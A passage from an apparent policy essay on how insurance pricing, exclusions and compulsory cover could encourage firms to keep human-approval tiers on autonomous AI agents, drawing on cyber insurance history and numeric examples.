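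*The Evolution of Cyberinsurance*, a theoretical paper from 2006, describes the usual remedy. If insurers can observe how much care a firm takes and set the premium accordingly, insurance increases spending on protection. They can also refuse claims from firms that failed to maintain reasonable security. But an agent's tier can change overnight, so an insurer learns little from an annual questionnaire and needs approval logs or regular data from the vendor. If the insurer refuses a claim and the firm can't afford the damages itself, a customer harmed by the agent may go unpaid.

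Competition among insurers can weaken the incentive too. A firm with a fully autonomous agent would prefer an insurer that doesn't ask about approvals. If half of an insurer's customers use the most autonomous tier in the table and half use the least autonomous, it can charge everyone $36,300 and collect the same total as it would by pricing the tiers separately. The fully autonomous firms then save $29,700 each and have no reason to change tiers.

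If another insurer can recognise the careful firms and offer them cover for $6,600, those firms will leave, and the first insurer will have to raise its price towards $66,000. Xu and colleagues found the same pattern in their simulations, where low-risk customers left until mostly financial firms remained. Competition can therefore lead to risk-rated premiums, but only once insurers know which firms are risky. In the example, an insurer with 100 autonomous customers would see about five losses a year and learn quickly, but it would learn much more slowly if the losses came all at once every 20 years.

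Losses could well come all at once, because three companies supply the models for over 80% of business deployments, according to Trout and colleagues. Suppose an insurer charges 1,000 firms with autonomous agents $66,000 each and so collects $66 million a year. If the firms' failures are independent, about 50 firms lose $400,000 each in a typical year, and the insurer pays $20 million. If a single defect in a shared model causes all the losses, the insurer pays nothing in most years but owes $400 million about once every 20 years. The expected loss is the same, but adding customers who use the same model doesn't spread the risk. An executive at the insurance broker Aon said the industry could absorb a single $400 million loss but not 10,000 claims caused by one AI provider's error, according to a Financial Times quote in Infosecurity Magazine.

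Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers exclude failures of the underlying model from coverage for now. This would keep premiums affordable, but it would also remove part of the financial incentive to keep autonomy tiers. Requiring a person to approve large payments can limit the damage from a defective model, but an insurer that doesn't cover such defects has no reason to discount premiums for that protection. Insurers would also need detailed logs to tell a faulty model from a badly configured agent, and without those logs the exclusion would lead to disputes over claims.

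Any limit on what an insurer pays has a similar effect. If the policy in the example pays at most $100,000, the premium for full autonomy falls from $66,000 to $16,500, while the premium with every action approved stays at $6,600, a difference of only $9,900. A firm that could not pay the remaining $300,000 itself would have little reason to care about that part of the loss. Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to offer almost no cover for disasters that cost more than about $50 billion. Governments would have to bear most of that risk, so premiums will do little to discourage firms from taking it.

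Large companies may not buy cover. A company that can easily absorb a $400,000 loss doesn't need to pay an insurer to hold reserves. Full approval costs it $45,000 and prevents $18,000 of expected loss, so it drops the tier. This is efficient if the company pays for all the harm its agents cause. If it doesn't, there is also no insurer to examine those agents. Insurance may therefore have the least influence on the companies with the most agents.

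### What cyber insurance achieved

Cyber insurers have faced many of these problems for more than two decades. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience Through Insurance* (2025) describes how insurers began with hands-on security assessments but moved to light questionnaires as they competed for customers. Woods, in *A Turning Point for Cyber Insurance*, explains that buyers and brokers sought out insurers with the lowest standards and prices, which kept better-informed insurers from using what they knew. This changed only because of heavy losses from ransomware, in which criminals lock a victim's data and demand payment.

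Insurers then demanded more and came to agree on minimum protections such as multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. Trout and colleagues argue that insurers could have spread these measures much earlier if they had held to common standards, which would have reduced the surge in losses and premiums in 2020 and 2021.

Some evidence suggests that insured firms did better as a result. A survey of German businesses, cited by Trout and colleagues, found that cyber losses rose by about 70% over four years among insured firms, compared with about 250% across the economy. But firms that buy insurance may already care more about security, and insurers turn away some of the riskiest applicants.

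The insurers' own results have the same weakness. In the best-performing quarter of cyber insurers, claims averaged 29% of premiums, and the gap between the best and worst quarters of insurers widened from 53 to 74 percentage points when ransomware surged in 2020. Trout and colleagues think good pricing alone can't explain differences this large. Still, an insurer can get a low claims ratio by choosing customers who were already safe, without making anyone safer.

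Researchers who study the market have been more cautious. Woods and Moore, in *Does Insurance Have a Future in Governing Cybersecurity?*, find that insurers assess firms' security and prescribe improvements, but that market pressures limit the effect. *Insurance and enterprise*, based on interviews with people in the industry, points out that strict conditions burden customers and lose insurers business. Insurers therefore also tried to reduce losses after an attack, for example by providing specialists to help the victim recover.

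Help after an incident involving an agent works when the firm can restore the data or reverse the payment. It doesn't work for a leaked medical record, so insurers would still need to require approval or some other safeguard for irreversible actions.

Insurance may suit agents better than it suited cybercrime in one respect. Insuring against crime can encourage criminals, who know that an insured victim can pay, but an agent doesn't delete more files because its owner is insured. The same problem returns when fraudsters manipulate an agent into paying them, so insurers have more reason to hope for progress on accidents than on fraud.

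Insurers will most likely ask few questions about autonomy tiers until they have paid for several expensive failures. Until then, firms that skip tiers may pay little more for insurance than firms that don't.

### Should cover be compulsory?

Compulsory insurance would address the problem of a reckless entrant that can't pay for the harm it causes. In the earlier model, that entrant expected to pay only 3 of the 30 in harm it caused by skipping tiers. If the law required it to insure against the full loss, and the insurer correctly priced the risk of its autonomy tier, skipping would raise its premium by at least 30 but gain it only 10 in business. The entrant would therefore not skip tiers, and any victims could collect from the insurer.

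Workplace injury insurance in the United States is an encouraging precedent. According to Trout and colleagues, states made it compulsory in the early 20th century, and insurers then sent inspectors and safety engineers into factories. Injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945. Better machinery also contributed, so it's unclear how much of the fall was due to compulsory insurance.

Requiring firms to buy insurance could make lax insurers a bigger problem. A firm that must buy a policy, but has no assets to protect, wants the cheapest one that satisfies the law. If insurers charge a flat premium, the insurance would compensate victims, but firms would have just as much reason to skip tiers. The government would have to set minimum coverage limits, forbid exclusions that remove most of the coverage, and make sure that insurers check how the agents work.

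Requiring insurance would also give insurers the power to decide who may use agents. In 2026, policies were limited to about $50 million and many insurers were adding exclusions, so a broad requirement would have stopped some useful and fairly safe deployments. It would also be hard to define which software needed cover, and a shop whose agent only drafts emails should not have to buy any.

A narrow insurance requirement is easier to defend than a broad one. It could apply only to agents that can do serious, irreversible harm to outsiders without a person's approval, such as those that move customers' money or operate dangerous equipment. A firm that kept an approval step would be exempt, so it would have to pay for insurance only if it gave the agent full autonomy. To qualify for the exemption, the firm would have to show that a person actually reviewed the agent's actions before approving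 them.

Banks and payment providers could require insurance without a new law by admitting only insured agents. Trout and colleagues recommend other steps that would not force anyone to buy cover. Regulators would tell insurers to end silent coverage by a set date, and reinsurers, which insure the insurers, would require minimum checks on customers' agents. These steps would make premiums more informative, and unless they came first, compulsory cover would do little to protect autonomy tiers.

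Where losses are too large for ordinary insurers, firms could insure each other. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American nuclear operators created an institute to inspect one another's plants, and a mutual insurer gave discounts for good results. Trout and colleagues report that serious incidents declined sharply. Members of such a scheme pay when another member is careless, so they have a reason to check whether a rival has skipped a tier. AI developers are few enough to try this, but the many thousands of firms that deploy agents would find it much harder to watch each other.
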